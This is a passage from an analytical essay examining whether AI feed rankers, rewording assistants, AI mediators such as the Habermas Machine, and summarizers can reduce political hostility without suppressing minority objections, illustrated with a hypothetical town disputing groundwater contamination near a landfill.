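Without such rules, people may ignore the other side and lose useful evidence. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 20 percent chance that solvents have reached the groundwater. The rival camp reports a positive result from a test that is right 90 percent of the time. If he trusts the report, then by Bayes' rule his estimate should rise to 69 percent. But if he thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the camp would have reported solvents whatever the test found, it should rise only to 30 percent. He is reasoning correctly from his suspicion, but if the suspicion is unfounded,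 he has discarded most of the evidence.

Building trust would fix that if the camp deserves it, but trusting a camp that really does invent results would make the resident's beliefs less accurate.

Distrust can also divide a whole community. In the bounded confidence model, which Zollman reviews, people average their opinions only with those within a set distance of their own. Suppose six residents guess what percentage of the garden wells are contaminated: 10, 20, 30, 70, 80 and 90. If each ignores any guess more than 30 points away, the first three settle on 20 and the others settle on 80. If they consider guesses up to 45 points away, the two residents nearest the middle take each other's guesses into account, and their new guesses gradually draw the others toward the middle. After four rounds, all six agree on 50.

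If the true figure is 50 percent, the average of the divided town's guesses is exactly right throughout, but neither camp ever learns this, and whichever camp wins the vote will act on a figure 30 points off. If the true figure is 80 percent, however, listening more widely will pull three people away from the right answer.

Two other families of models that Zollman describes also produce polarization. In the first, which Robert Axelrod introduced in 1997, people are more likely to copy neighbors who already resemble them. In the second, called Laputa, people gather information from the world and from each other while judging how reliable their sources are. The danger is more credible because three such different mechanisms lead to similar results, though the models show only what could happen.

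Data from real people are less clear. In an experiment that Zollman summarizes, Granovskiy and colleagues (2015) found that participants ignored some opinions, which partly fits the bounded confidence model. The experiments on outside critics described earlier also show that people resist criticism from another group. But members of the partisan groups that Becker and colleagues studied learned from each other's answers, perhaps because they wanted to be accurate and everyone in a group belonged to the same party. That experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether people will learn from opponents they distrust.

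### Having differences and exchanging them

A town can therefore have many viewpoints and still gain little from them. Cohesion might make people's views more alike, as people who become friends adopt the same sources and assumptions, but it might also lead people to share a larger proportion of the differences that remain.

The formula for correlated errors shows how these effects could offset each other. Suppose the town has two camps of 50 people. Within each camp, errors have a correlation of 0.1, but the two camps' errors are uncorrelated because the camps rely on different sources. The council belongs to one camp and ignores the other.

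| Situation | Worth in independent estimates |
|---|---|
| The council hears only its own camp | 8.5 |
| It hears both camps, which still think differently | 17 |
| It hears both, and errors across the whole town correlate at 0.1 | 9.2 |
| It hears both, and errors across the whole town correlate at 0.15 | 6.3 |

Listening to both camps doubles what the council knows as long as the camps stay different. If peace makes them think alike, most of the gain disappears, and if the correlation is slightly higher still, the council is worse informed than when it ignored half the town. None of the experiments here made rivals friendlier and then measured how far their errors converged, so we don't know which row describes a real town after mediation.

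Exchanging answers also reduces diversity, even when it improves accuracy. People in Becker's decentralized networks became more accurate by moving their answers much closer together. This helps with a single question, but their answers to a second question on the same subject would be less varied. The town can limit this loss by asking residents to write down what they know before showing them a summary, and by keeping those first answers after everyone has agreed.

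## Can AI lower hostility without lowering disagreement?

Supporters of conflict-reducing AI say it can make opponents friendlier without making them think alike. They want it to reduce contempt, which includes insults, threats and the belief that people on the other side are not worth hearing. If software can do this without changing opinions, a town council could become more willing to listen and still hear the objections it needs to hear. Two experiments on real social media feeds lowered hostility slightly, but neither measured whether civil objections still reached people.

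### The case for targeting contempt

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calls disagreement a basic feature of democracy that is not necessarily harmful. Its stated goal is to make destructive conflict constructive, not to eliminate conflict or enforce consensus.

Hostility can also silence people. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking greater affective polarization with more self-censorship. It also describes disputes that people could discuss productively but avoid because the social and emotional burden is too great. Reducing hostility could therefore lead people to disagree more openly.

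Hiding hostile posts may not do much harm to error correction either. Wichers, who otherwise criticizes consensus-seeking AI, observes that outrage on social media attracts clicks but rarely gets an institution to respond.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues explain why designers should not treat changed opinions as success. Several research teams have used chatbots to move people toward the middle of a scale on political issues. Someone who goes from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale after a brief chat may have reconsidered, become tired, or deferred to a machine that sounded authoritative, and the score doesn't show which. A designer who wants to protect error correction therefore has reason to try to reduce hostility, and to worry if opinions change too.

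### Adversaries, tension and anger

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that politics always divides people into "us" and "them", and that a supposedly rational consensus hides somebody's exercise of power. She proposes agonistic democracy, in which citizens treat opponents as adversaries rather than enemies to destroy. They fight their opponents' ideas but accept their right to defend them. She warns that when mainstream parties agree on too much, political passions find worse outlets, such as far-right movements.

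Stray and colleagues cite agonistic theory in support of their experiment because they hope, roughly, that a feed can turn enemies into adversaries. Wichers names Mouffe among the theorists who think democracies must resist the drive toward consensus. Both can draw on her work, because she objects to hatred and to false harmony. But she wants sharp alternatives and strong feelings to survive, so a feed that satisfied her would carry fierce attacks on the well project as well as polite ones. A researcher who measures only hostility can't tell whether a feed carries both.

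Wichers describes how AI brought a disagreement into the open. Before Japan's lower-house election in 2026, a new party, Team Mirai, ran a chatbot that received more than 38,000 questions and more than 6,000 suggestions from voters. Other parties were promising to cut the consumption tax, but a significant minority of voters doubted the idea, partly because the tax pays for social programs. Team Mirai took up their position and won 11 seats. But the chatbot's published code contained a list of blocked terms that restricted its answers on some issues.

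In 1963, while in jail for protesting against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama, Martin Luther King Jr. answered eight white clergymen who had called the protests untimely. His *Letter from Birmingham Jail* criticized white moderates for preferring "a negative peace which is the absence of tension" to a positive peace, which he defined as the presence of justice. He wrote that the protesters had brought existing tension to the surface, where people could see it and deal with it.

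Martin Luther King's "Letter from Birmingham Jail" is courteous, so software that demoted only insults would not affect it, but software that demoted whatever made readers tense would demote the letter too. The letter also expresses deep disappointment with moderates, and removing that would remove part of its message.

Anger can likewise be part of a complaint's meaning. "The groundwater may contain solvents" reports a possible fact, while "You knew about the landfill and chose the site anyway" accuses someone of wrongdoing. People ordinarily use anger to show that they are making such an accusation and how serious they think it is. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan argues in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) that anger can be a fitting response to a real injustice even when it makes matters worse for the angry person. If a council receives only calm messages, it may struggle to distinguish emergencies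 from nuisances.

Anger is unreliable evidence, though. People get furious about things that never happened, and a rival contractor can fake outrage. Insults are even less useful, since the council learns nothing about the water when someone calls the engineer a crook's errand boy. There is therefore a strong case for targeting insults and threats, and a weaker one for targeting outrage and alarm. The feed experiments demoted both kinds.

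### Six months of rearranged feeds

Stray and colleagues recruited 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts in their feeds. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included a presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to the platforms' usual feeds or to one of five rankers, programs that choose and order posts.

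Three of the rankers came from a competition among research teams. The other two used Perspective, a set of text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. In the table, an asterisk marks an effect that was statistically significant for that ranker alone. The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary.

| Ranker | How it chose posts | Change in affective polarization |
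|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that scored high for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity | −0.015 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but also moved down items that scored high for insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar qualities | −0.042* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defied stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat | −0.020 |
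| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about political or social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value | −0.011 |
| Add News | Inserted news on topics the person already saw, from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044* |

Across all five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations on an index combining warmth toward each party with comfort about having friends in it. The gap in warmth shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, enough to reverse about two and a half years of the recent American increase. The change in the index was statistically significant, but the change in warmth alone narrowly missed the usual threshold. General trust in people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

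Stray and colleagues found no overall effect on news knowledge, well-being, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly when their feeds used the Add News or Challenging Stereotypes ranker. They spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit and a little more on X.

The gap between participants' feelings toward the two parties shrank because they felt slightly warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own. The two shifts were about the same size, although neither was statistically significant by itself. Cooler feelings toward one's own party might make it easier to accept criticism of it. But participants found it no easier to see things from the other party's point of view, which is the change a listening council would need.

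The Add News ranker is the most encouraging for anyone worried about dissent, because it lowered hostility without removing or deliberately demoting any posts. News could make up at most 15 percent of the feed, so a post might move from 85th place to 100th. Diverse Approval, the ranker built most directly around agreement, had the smallest estimated effect. But the differences between rankers are uncertain. Stray and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the ranker that demoted toxic posts from the one that only promoted constructive ones.

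The effects might be larger if a whole platform adopted such a ranker. Stray and colleagues expect that journalists, politicians and other popular writers would adapt to a feed that rewarded constructive posts. Some would presumably make the same criticism more politely. Others might learn that warnings do badly and stop writing them. An experiment that changes a few thousand readers' feeds can't show which response is more common.

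### Demoting hostile posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested a narrower change in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Their ten-day experiment, first described in the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), involved 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. The researchers left everyone's feed unchanged for the first three days.

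A language model then checked each political post for eight features:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to have contact with the other party's supporters
- biased evaluation of politicized facts

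The researchers treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. Their software moved hostile posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while comparison groups kept their normal feeds. After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer toward the other party than their comparison group on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points cooler than theirs. People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but the researchers detected no emotional difference the day after the experiment. They did not test how long the extra warmth lasted.

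One of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern Global News that "we didn't remove anything", citing possible concerns about censorship. But the demotion was steep. The number of places that a post moved down was

position × number of hostile features × 10

A post in third place with five hostile features would drop 150 places, while the median participant saw only 94 posts a day. Participants' exposure to hostile posts fell by 91 percent. The posts stayed on X, where other people could read them, but most participants would have had to scroll a long way to find them.

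About a third of the political posts in participants' feeds counted as hostile. The definition covered more than contempt. It included opposition to cooperation between the parties, which is a political position. It also included biased evaluation of facts, and the researchers told the language model that a post with this feature may "discuss a controversial issue with a certain political stance". Neither feature was enough to demote a post, because the rule required four. But dislike, distrust, avoidance of the other side and biased evaluation of facts tended to appear together.

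Suppose someone living near a landfill writes, "The people behind this deal lied about the landfill. You can't trust anyone these days, and I want nothing to do with that party until someone tests the water." The post could plausibly meet the four criteria, and the demand for a water test would then drop in the feed along with the anger.

A narrower filter might protect more dissent but reduce hostility less. Piccardi and colleagues found that participants who saw more posts that opposed cooperation, evaluated facts in a biased way, or expressed dislike ended the study colder toward the other party. This comparison was exploratory, so it doesn't establish that the political content of those posts caused the coldness.

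### What happened to disagreement in the experiments

Neither team set out to measure error correction, and their results cover only small parts of it.

| Outcome | Stray and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Positions on issues | Asked about nine issues at the start, to personalize one ranker, but reported no later change | Not measured |
| Reach of civil but unpopular views | Not measured | Not measured |
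| Political participation | No detectable effect on interest in the campaign; offline participation not measured | Not measured |
| Activity on the platform | Reactions, shares and similar actions fell on Facebook and rose on X | No significant difference in new posts or replies |

The unchanged number of posts and replies is mild evidence that participants did not fall silent, but they could have posted just as often while leaving out their objections. Stray and colleagues collected 196 million items that participants saw and 1.2 million posts and comments that they wrote, which researchers could use to check whether some views went missing.

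Piccardi and colleagues measured how skeptical people were of facts that favored the other party, which is close to measuring whether they hear the other side. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts became less skeptical, but the change was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. The result is therefore only weak evidence for the optimists' view.

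Stray and colleagues also tested news knowledge by asking participants which of five recent headlines were true, after altering some to make them false. The average effect was close to zero, but participants who were not Democrats did worse by about 0.15 standard deviations. The analysis does not appear to account for Democrats and others changing differently over an election season regardless of their feeds. The rankers may not have caused the drop, but it is a reason to test knowledge separately for each political group.

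### When classifiers mistake content for tone

The ranker that demoted toxic posts gave each post a score. It averaged the six good qualities in the table of rankers and then subtracted

(fearmongering + stereotyping) / 6 + (scapegoating + moral outrage + alienation) / 18 + (toxicity + identity attack + insult + threat) / 8

Each quality's score runs from 0 to 1. The last four qualities, which mostly concern how people treat each other, account for half of the largest possible penalty. Much of the other half depends on what a post says. Jigsaw defines fearmongering as deliberately arousing fear or alarm about an issue, which a sincere warning also does.

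Suppose a landfill resident considers two ways of reporting the smell:

- **Alarmed:** "My well stinks of solvent, and the council is about to pipe this poison to your children."
- **Calm:** "My well has smelled of solvent since March. Has anyone tested the groundwater?"

The classifier scores behind this table are invented, but the weights are the ranker's own.

| Part of the score | Alarmed | Calm |
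|---|---|---|
| Average of the good qualities | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Fearmongering (0.8 and 0.2) | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| Scapegoating (0.3 and 0) and moral outrage (0.6 and 0) | −0.05 | 0 |
| Toxicity (0.2 and 0) | −0.03 | 0 |
| **Total** | **0.09** | **0.42** |

Nearly two-thirds of the alarmed post's penalty is for fearmongering, though the post doesn't insult anyone. The resident could write the calm version instead, but it leaves out the reason for urgency, which is that the council will decide soon. People who are frightened or unused to writing in public may also find the calm version harder to write.

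Other rankers filtered content more openly. Challenging Stereotypes would not insert posts that its language model rated too pessimistic, too inflammatory or too niche. It also excluded posts that scored high for conspiracy, a category that included posts reflecting a lack of social trust. From mid-November, Diverse Approval stopped inserting posts about city and state politics. A complaint about three smelly garden wells could fail nearly all of these tests. The filters applied only to posts the software might insert, but the inserted posts replaced political posts already in the feed, which could include a neighbor's warning.

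Classifiers can also misread the way particular groups speak. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on existing collections of rated tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The bias came from the people who had rated the tweets. Raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them about its dialect.

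Newer systems have the same problem. In a 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Cinoo Lee and colleagues studied posts from a neighborhood social network. They found that five widely used moderation systems, including recent language models, disproportionately flagged people's accounts of experiencing racism as toxic. Human users did too, but less so when the researchers reworded the moderation guidelines. Accounts of racism are unpleasant, but a society needs them to notice injustice.

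Accuracy figures can hide this kind of error. Jigsaw's classifiers for fearmongering and moral outrage score 0.93 on a standard test. This means that if raters labeled only one of two comments as outrage, the classifier would score that comment higher 93 percent of the time. The test measures agreement with the raters, so if they mistake a report of racism for an attack, a classifier scores higher by reproducing their mistake.

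Careful checking helps identify classifiers that are unsuitable for ranking posts. Stray and colleagues dropped the classifiers for profanity, sexually explicit language and flirtation because they flagged too many constructive posts. They also dropped a nuance classifier after finding that it mostly responded to comment length. They compared the rankers' effects on White readers and others, but did not report whether the rankers demoted Black writers' posts more often.

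### Changing the words and leaving the choice to the writer

Software can also help people reword messages before sending them. Lisa Argyle and colleagues tested this in *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), an experiment in which pairs of Americans discussed gun regulation online. In some pairs, one person occasionally received three rewordings of their message from GPT-3, an early large language model. That person could send one of them, edit any of the messages or send the original unchanged.

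The suggestions improved the tone of the conversations, raised people's ratings of their quality, and reduced political divisiveness. They did not systematically change the content of the conversations or people's views on gun policy. The evidence that AI can change tone without suppressing disagreement is better here than in the feed experiments, because the researchers measured both.

Gun policy is an easy case in one respect, since most Americans know the main positions and a politer message can still make the writer's position clear. Rewording can more easily obscure an uncertain observation. If an assistant changed "my well smells of solvent" to "I have some concerns about water quality", it would remove the most useful fact. Writers in Argyle's experiment could reject such a suggestion, but when a platform ranks a post lower in thousands of feeds, its writer can't reject the change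 and may never find out.

Unchanged views suggest that politeness didn't pressure people into agreement. But they may also mean that the conversations failed to correct factual errors, which good conversations should sometimes do.

The most pleasant conversations may not be the most useful. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants talked with an AI chatbot that represented either their own political group or the opposing one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. Participants were most satisfied when the chatbot represented their own side and agreed with them, and these conversations also left them most willing to discuss politics with the group the chatbot represented. Yet the quality of the discussion, judged partly from what participants wrote, did not measurably fall when the chatbot defied expectations, and it rose when a supposed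 opponent agreed. Designers who maximize satisfaction could therefore steer people away from conversations in which they reason at least as well.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have built CONSIDER, a prototype that presents users with a serious opposing opinion, written by a language model, on a divisive moral issue. It aims to help users understand their own values better without risking their reputation, whether or not they change their minds. This might keep people in the habit of arguing, but an objection that a resident makes only in private to a chatbot never reaches the council.

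## Agreement as the target: AI mediators and summarizers

AI mediators and summarizers pass people's objections on to the rest of the group or to whoever will decide. But a mediator is designed to produce wording that people will agree on, and a summary can include only a fraction of what people wrote, so either one can leave out a minority's view. The best-tested mediator preserved minority views quite well in its text, but the people who read that text still moved, on balance, toward the majority's view.

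### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Google DeepMind named its mediator after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, in the team's summary, proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. The Habermas Machine works with groups of about five people, who never talk to each other directly. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* describes a procedure that takes about 15 minutes per question:

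1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the paragraphs and drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second, smaller model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The software treats these predictions as ballots in a simulated election and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to get several winning drafts.
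5. The participants rank these drafts themselves, and the software picks the overall winner.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The system drafts new statements that take the critiques into account. The participants rank them, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The software counts the ballots by the Schulze method, which picks the statement that would beat every other statement in a head-to-head vote, if there is one. Suppose five residents of the town use the system, and the second model predicts these rankings:

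| Draft statement | Three residents worried about bills | Two residents beside the landfill |
|---|---|---|
| Build the wells and cap water bills | 1st | 3rd |
| Do the same, but only if the groundwater tests clean | 2nd | 1st |
| Don't build the wells | 3rd | 2nd |

The first draft beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins even though two residents like it least. The three who prefer it might barely care whether the statement mentions a test, but the method counts only how they rank the drafts. If each first place earned two points and each second place one, the draft with the test would beat the first draft by 7 points to 6, so the counting rule alone can decide whether an objection survives. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up essay about the system, notes that designers could choose a rule that gives minorities more influence.

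The real system offers a minority more protection than this example does, because it considers more drafts and lets people criticize the winner.

### What happened to minority views in the text

DeepMind first compared the system with human mediators. It recruited 75 groups of six people and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement their group preferred to the AI's. Participants preferred the AI's statements to the human mediators' 56 percent of the time.

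The margin is modest, and the human mediators were trained amateurs. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no significant difference in how well the AI's and the human mediators' statements included the minority's view.

The team also measured how far each group statement leaned toward each side. It used software to place every opinion and statement on a line from "no" to "yes", then calculated how much weight the minority's opinions would need for a weighted average of the group's opinions to match the statement's position. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, more than the minority's share of the group.

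To see how much difference this makes, suppose the majority's opinions average +0.6 on the line and the minority's average −0.6:

- first statement: 0.71 × 0.6 − 0.29 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25
- revised statement: 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.36 × 0.6 ≈ 0.17

The revised statement still leans toward the majority's view but is closer to the middle. Participants preferred revised statements to first versions about two-thirds of the time. They ranked revisions higher when the system had access to their critiques than when it did not, so the critiques improved the text.

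This is good evidence that the system did not simply write for the majority. But the measure shows only how strongly a text leans toward yes or no, not which reasons it gives. A resident who opposes the wells over construction costs and one who opposes them over solvents could be at the same point on the line. A statement could therefore give opponents their full weight while discussing the costs at length and leaving out the solvents.

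### What happened to the people

Participants rated their positions before and after the discussion. In the first of three main experiments, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side of an issue rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent, and the other two showed similar shifts. The gap between the larger and smaller sides of a group grew by about eight percentage points on average.

Some of this movement favored minorities. Across the three experiments, the initial minority gained supporters in 20 to 26 percent of discussions, and the initial majority in 29 to 32 percent. On average, people's ratings shifted toward the majority's position.

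So a minority can have more than its share of influence on the text while its members are moving toward the majority's view. Someone who reads only the statement may find the minority's concern in it and conclude that the group still contains people who will press the point, when some of them may have already changed their minds.

In two-thirds of discussions, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original written opinion did. A council that surveyed residents after mediation might therefore get answers that repeat the statement's wording and omit details found only in the original opinions.

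The drift could still be a good thing if people changed their minds for good reasons. Several things suggest they were not just giving in to pressure. They wrote in private, so unlike the students in Asch's line experiments, they did not have to contradict anyone face to face. According to the follow-up essay, they almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements did not move further toward the majority, so mere repetition of the majority's view is an unlikely explanation.

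Another 372 people, in 75 groups, read and rated each other's opinions but received no group statement, and their positions did not converge. Reading the opinions was apparently not enough, and something about seeing them combined in a shared statement made the difference. These groups also wrote no critiques, which might have mattered, but groups with human mediators wrote none either. In rounds where the human's statement beat the AI's, those groups' views converged about as much as other groups' did after AI mediation. That comparison was exploratory. If it holds up, the effect comes from this style of mediation and would also occur with a skilled human mediator.

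None of this shows whether participants were convinced or just deferred to what looked like the group's opinion, which people can do without feeling pressured.

### Why agreement is not evidence of accuracy

The Habermas Machine did no fact-checking, and DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that its statements may be badly informed if the participants are. If most of the town wrongly believed that a layer of clay protects the groundwater, the system could turn that belief into a clear, balanced paragraph that nearly everyone endorses.

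The team also ran a virtual citizens' assembly, in which 200 people chosen to resemble the British population met online for three weekly sessions. Real assemblies usually hear from experts and spend time establishing facts, but this one went straight to deliberation. Different groups discussed the same nine questions separately, and on five of them opinion tended to move in the same direction across groups:

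| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the last three shifts was weaker, and views on Brexit did not change. On asylum and national pride, a minority position gained majority support, so mediation does not always entrench the initial majority view.

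Separate groups that reached similar conclusions do not independently confirm each other, because they all used the same mediator, much as five council members might all rely on the same engineer's report. The team checked whether slanted statements could explain the shifts and found no evidence that they did. That makes political bias in the software less likely, but it does not show that the groups' conclusions are true. Most of the questions also depended partly on values, so there was no answer key for scoring the groups.

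AI can also help a group pool its facts. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 46 group discussions in which one job candidate was the best choice. An AI facilitator that addressed the whole group was better at bringing out information about that candidate than one that addressed members individually, or no facilitator. A system built to find missing information may need to keep a discussion open when one built to find agreement would close it.

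### Finding agreement or producing it

Critics of the Habermas Machine object to its goal as well as its results. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the design overvalues agreement, confines people to a private space and reduces their part in politics to writing and rating opinions. He also notes that its developers talk about both "finding common ground" and "generating agreement", which are different things.

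A mediator finds an agreement when it proposes something the town's residents would always have accepted but nobody had thought to propose, such as new wells with a cap on bills and a levy on developers. If some residents first had to give up their objections, the mediator has helped to produce the agreement. The experiments suggest that the Habermas Machine did some of both. In the first experiment, nearly a quarter of the groups had all their members on the same side of the issue from the start. About another sixth became unanimous only after the discussion, when at least one member had changed sides.

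Producing agreement isn't necessarily bad, since good arguments do it too. Error correction depends on whether people who drop an objection have received an answer to it, and the three landfill residents never did. A mediator that recorded which objections people withdrew, and why, would help a council see which ones had been dropped without an answer.

The choice of questions also limits the results. Palomo Hernández points out that a language model wrote the questions from human examples, and that the developers removed any questions likely to provoke offensive comments. This was sensible in an experiment with paid volunteers, but it probably excluded some of the disputes in which people most need a mediator and a minority has most reason to be angry.

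The ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra raises a different problem in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*. Participants never argue with each other, so they miss the friction through which people come to understand what their opponents value. The experiments did not measure trust, respect or empathy between participants, and Sætra worries that the system may find wording that creates an illusion of consensus while leaving the underlying tension in place. On this view, the Habermas Machine might not even produce much social cohesion, because people who have endorsed the same paragraph don't necessarily like or trust each other any more than before.

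The lack of argument also affects how well a group finds mistakes. If a resident tells a meeting that a garden well smells of solvent, someone can ask when the smell began or whether other wells smell too. In the Habermas Machine's procedure, participants cannot question each other. But a resident who would never speak at an angry meeting may be willing to write a paragraph in private.

Sætra also fears that people will examine a statement less critically if they think that a machine wrote it and that machines are neutral. Participants in DeepMind's experiments knew that an algorithm had written the group statements. Researchers could test this concern by showing people the same statement attributed to either a human or an AI.

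Others think the system is based on a misreading of Habermas, the philosopher it is named after. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation. The paper concludes that endorsement alone is a poor measure of deliberation, because people must also be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them.

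DeepMind's researchers anticipated some of this, and reply that a group statement need not express a single view. They add that people may endorse one because they regard it as the fair outcome of a discussion, a kind of "settled disagreement". The follow-up essay adds that a statement could record agreement on one point and disagreement on another. Such a statement would help the town because the council would learn that some residents still suspect a problem.

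The reply explains how people can endorse a statement without changing their minds. It does not explain why their positions on the issues moved, because the team measured those separately. The scoring also does not favor a statement that reports a disagreement over one that omits it, so the smoother statement wins if participants find it more pleasant to read and rank it higher.

### Newer mediators

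The 2024 results came from versions of Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022 and that current systems far surpass. But a newer model is not automatically a better mediator. The team found that its specially trained Chinchilla models outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had only received instructions. No one seems to have independently replicated the main experiments with human participants, so the best evidence about AI mediation still comes from the company that built the system.

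Michiel Bakker, one of the system's developers, has since worked on a platform where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how these agents interview their users and remember what they learn. Each agent writes an opinion, can propose group statements and ranks the proposals. Minorities could benefit from an agent's ability to add a statement when it judges that an important position is missing, and from users' ability to correct their agent at any time, which triggers a new count.

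But some of the variety disappears before the counting begins. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, with higher scores meaning more alike. Opinions that agents wrote by themselves scored 0.745, while those based on an interview about the specific topic scored 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents that knew more about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. The size of the difference is uncertain because the comparison includes only 33 opinions from interviews. But if a landfill resident's agent writes what a typical person might think about municipal wells, even a perfectly fair mediator will not receive the resident's report of the smell.

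Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. No method was best at producing both statements that the agents recognized as their own and statements that a policymaker could act on. A council usually wants a statement it can act on, so it may prefer a method that represents fewer people.

Other mediators look for deals. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), AI mediators in buyer-seller disputes used 38 percent of their opportunities to suggest trade-offs, while human mediators used 7 percent. Trade-offs can help resolve a conflict of interests, such as the town's dispute over who should pay for the wells, but they can't settle the question about solvents.

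Frequent use of these tools may have effects that don't show up in a single session. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models people who exchange views through a biased AI system, and finds that the bias grows as they continue to form opinions together. In the games in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents repeatedly described things to one another. When there were only a few agents, they adapted to human conventions and helped people agree. Agreement was also strong when agents made up a large share of the group, but it formed around the agents' conventions. Neither study was about policy, and researchers are also building tools that argue a dissenting minority's case. Still, a town that used one AI mediator for every dispute would have reason to check occasionally whose phrases and assumptions its residents had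 adopted.

### Minority views in larger groups

One dissenter makes up 20 percent of a group of five, but the three landfill residents make up 1 percent of a consultation with 300 people. DeepMind has not tested its system on groups of that size.

If software scores each draft by the average endorsement it receives, the size of the group can determine whether a sentence stays. Suppose a sentence about solvents raises the endorsement of the three landfill residents by two points each, or six in total. It makes the other 297 residents slightly uneasy and lowers their endorsement by 0.05 points each, or about 15 in total. The draft scores better without the sentence, although almost nobody minds it much. In a group of five with one landfill resident, the same sentence would add two points and subtract only 0.2, so it would stay.

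According to the follow-up essay, simply expanding the procedure to large groups could produce short, bland statements. It proposes splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the tables in ten clusters of ten, and finally combining the clusters. Three people who shared a concern and sat together would have far more weight at their table than in the whole town. But their concern would have to make it through all three rounds. If it had an even chance in each, it would reach the final statement one time in eight. The main advantage is that anyone could read the statements from each round and see where the concern was dropped.

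*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examines how well language models summarize the opinions of large groups. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, contains 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. The researchers had five language models summarize parts of these opinions. They then asked 4,500 other people to write their own opinion and rate how well a summary represented it. They used these ratings to train a separate judge model, which scored summaries by 18 language models.

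To study minority views more closely, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They identified minority views in two ways. They asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and they used software to pick out opinions with unusual content. The table shows how much lower the minority views scored for representation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

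| How the researchers identified minority views | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| People said their opinion was unusual | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Software found the content unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Most or all of the models had this gap on both questions. Minority groups are smaller, and small groups can have unusual averages by chance, so the researchers repeated the comparison with random groups of the same size as the ones the software picked. The gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.002.

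The gaps are larger than they look because the researchers fitted people's 1-to-5 ratings of summaries into the middle of the judge's scale, leaving room for another kind of judgment. A rating of 1 became 0.25 and a rating of 5 became 0.75, so a gap of 0.08 equals 0.64 points on the five-point scale, and a gap of 0.02 equals 0.16 points. The larger gap is substantial, but the smaller one would be hard for a reader to notice.

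The two methods picked out almost entirely different people. Many who felt alone in their opinion had written something common, such as that they weren't sure about tariffs and wanted more data. People who had something unusual to say often didn't know it was unusual, like the one who used AI to help ferment kombucha. The second group is probably more important for error correction, because its members are more likely to have information that nobody else has. They are also harder to protect, since they have no reason to insist on an observation they don't know is rare.

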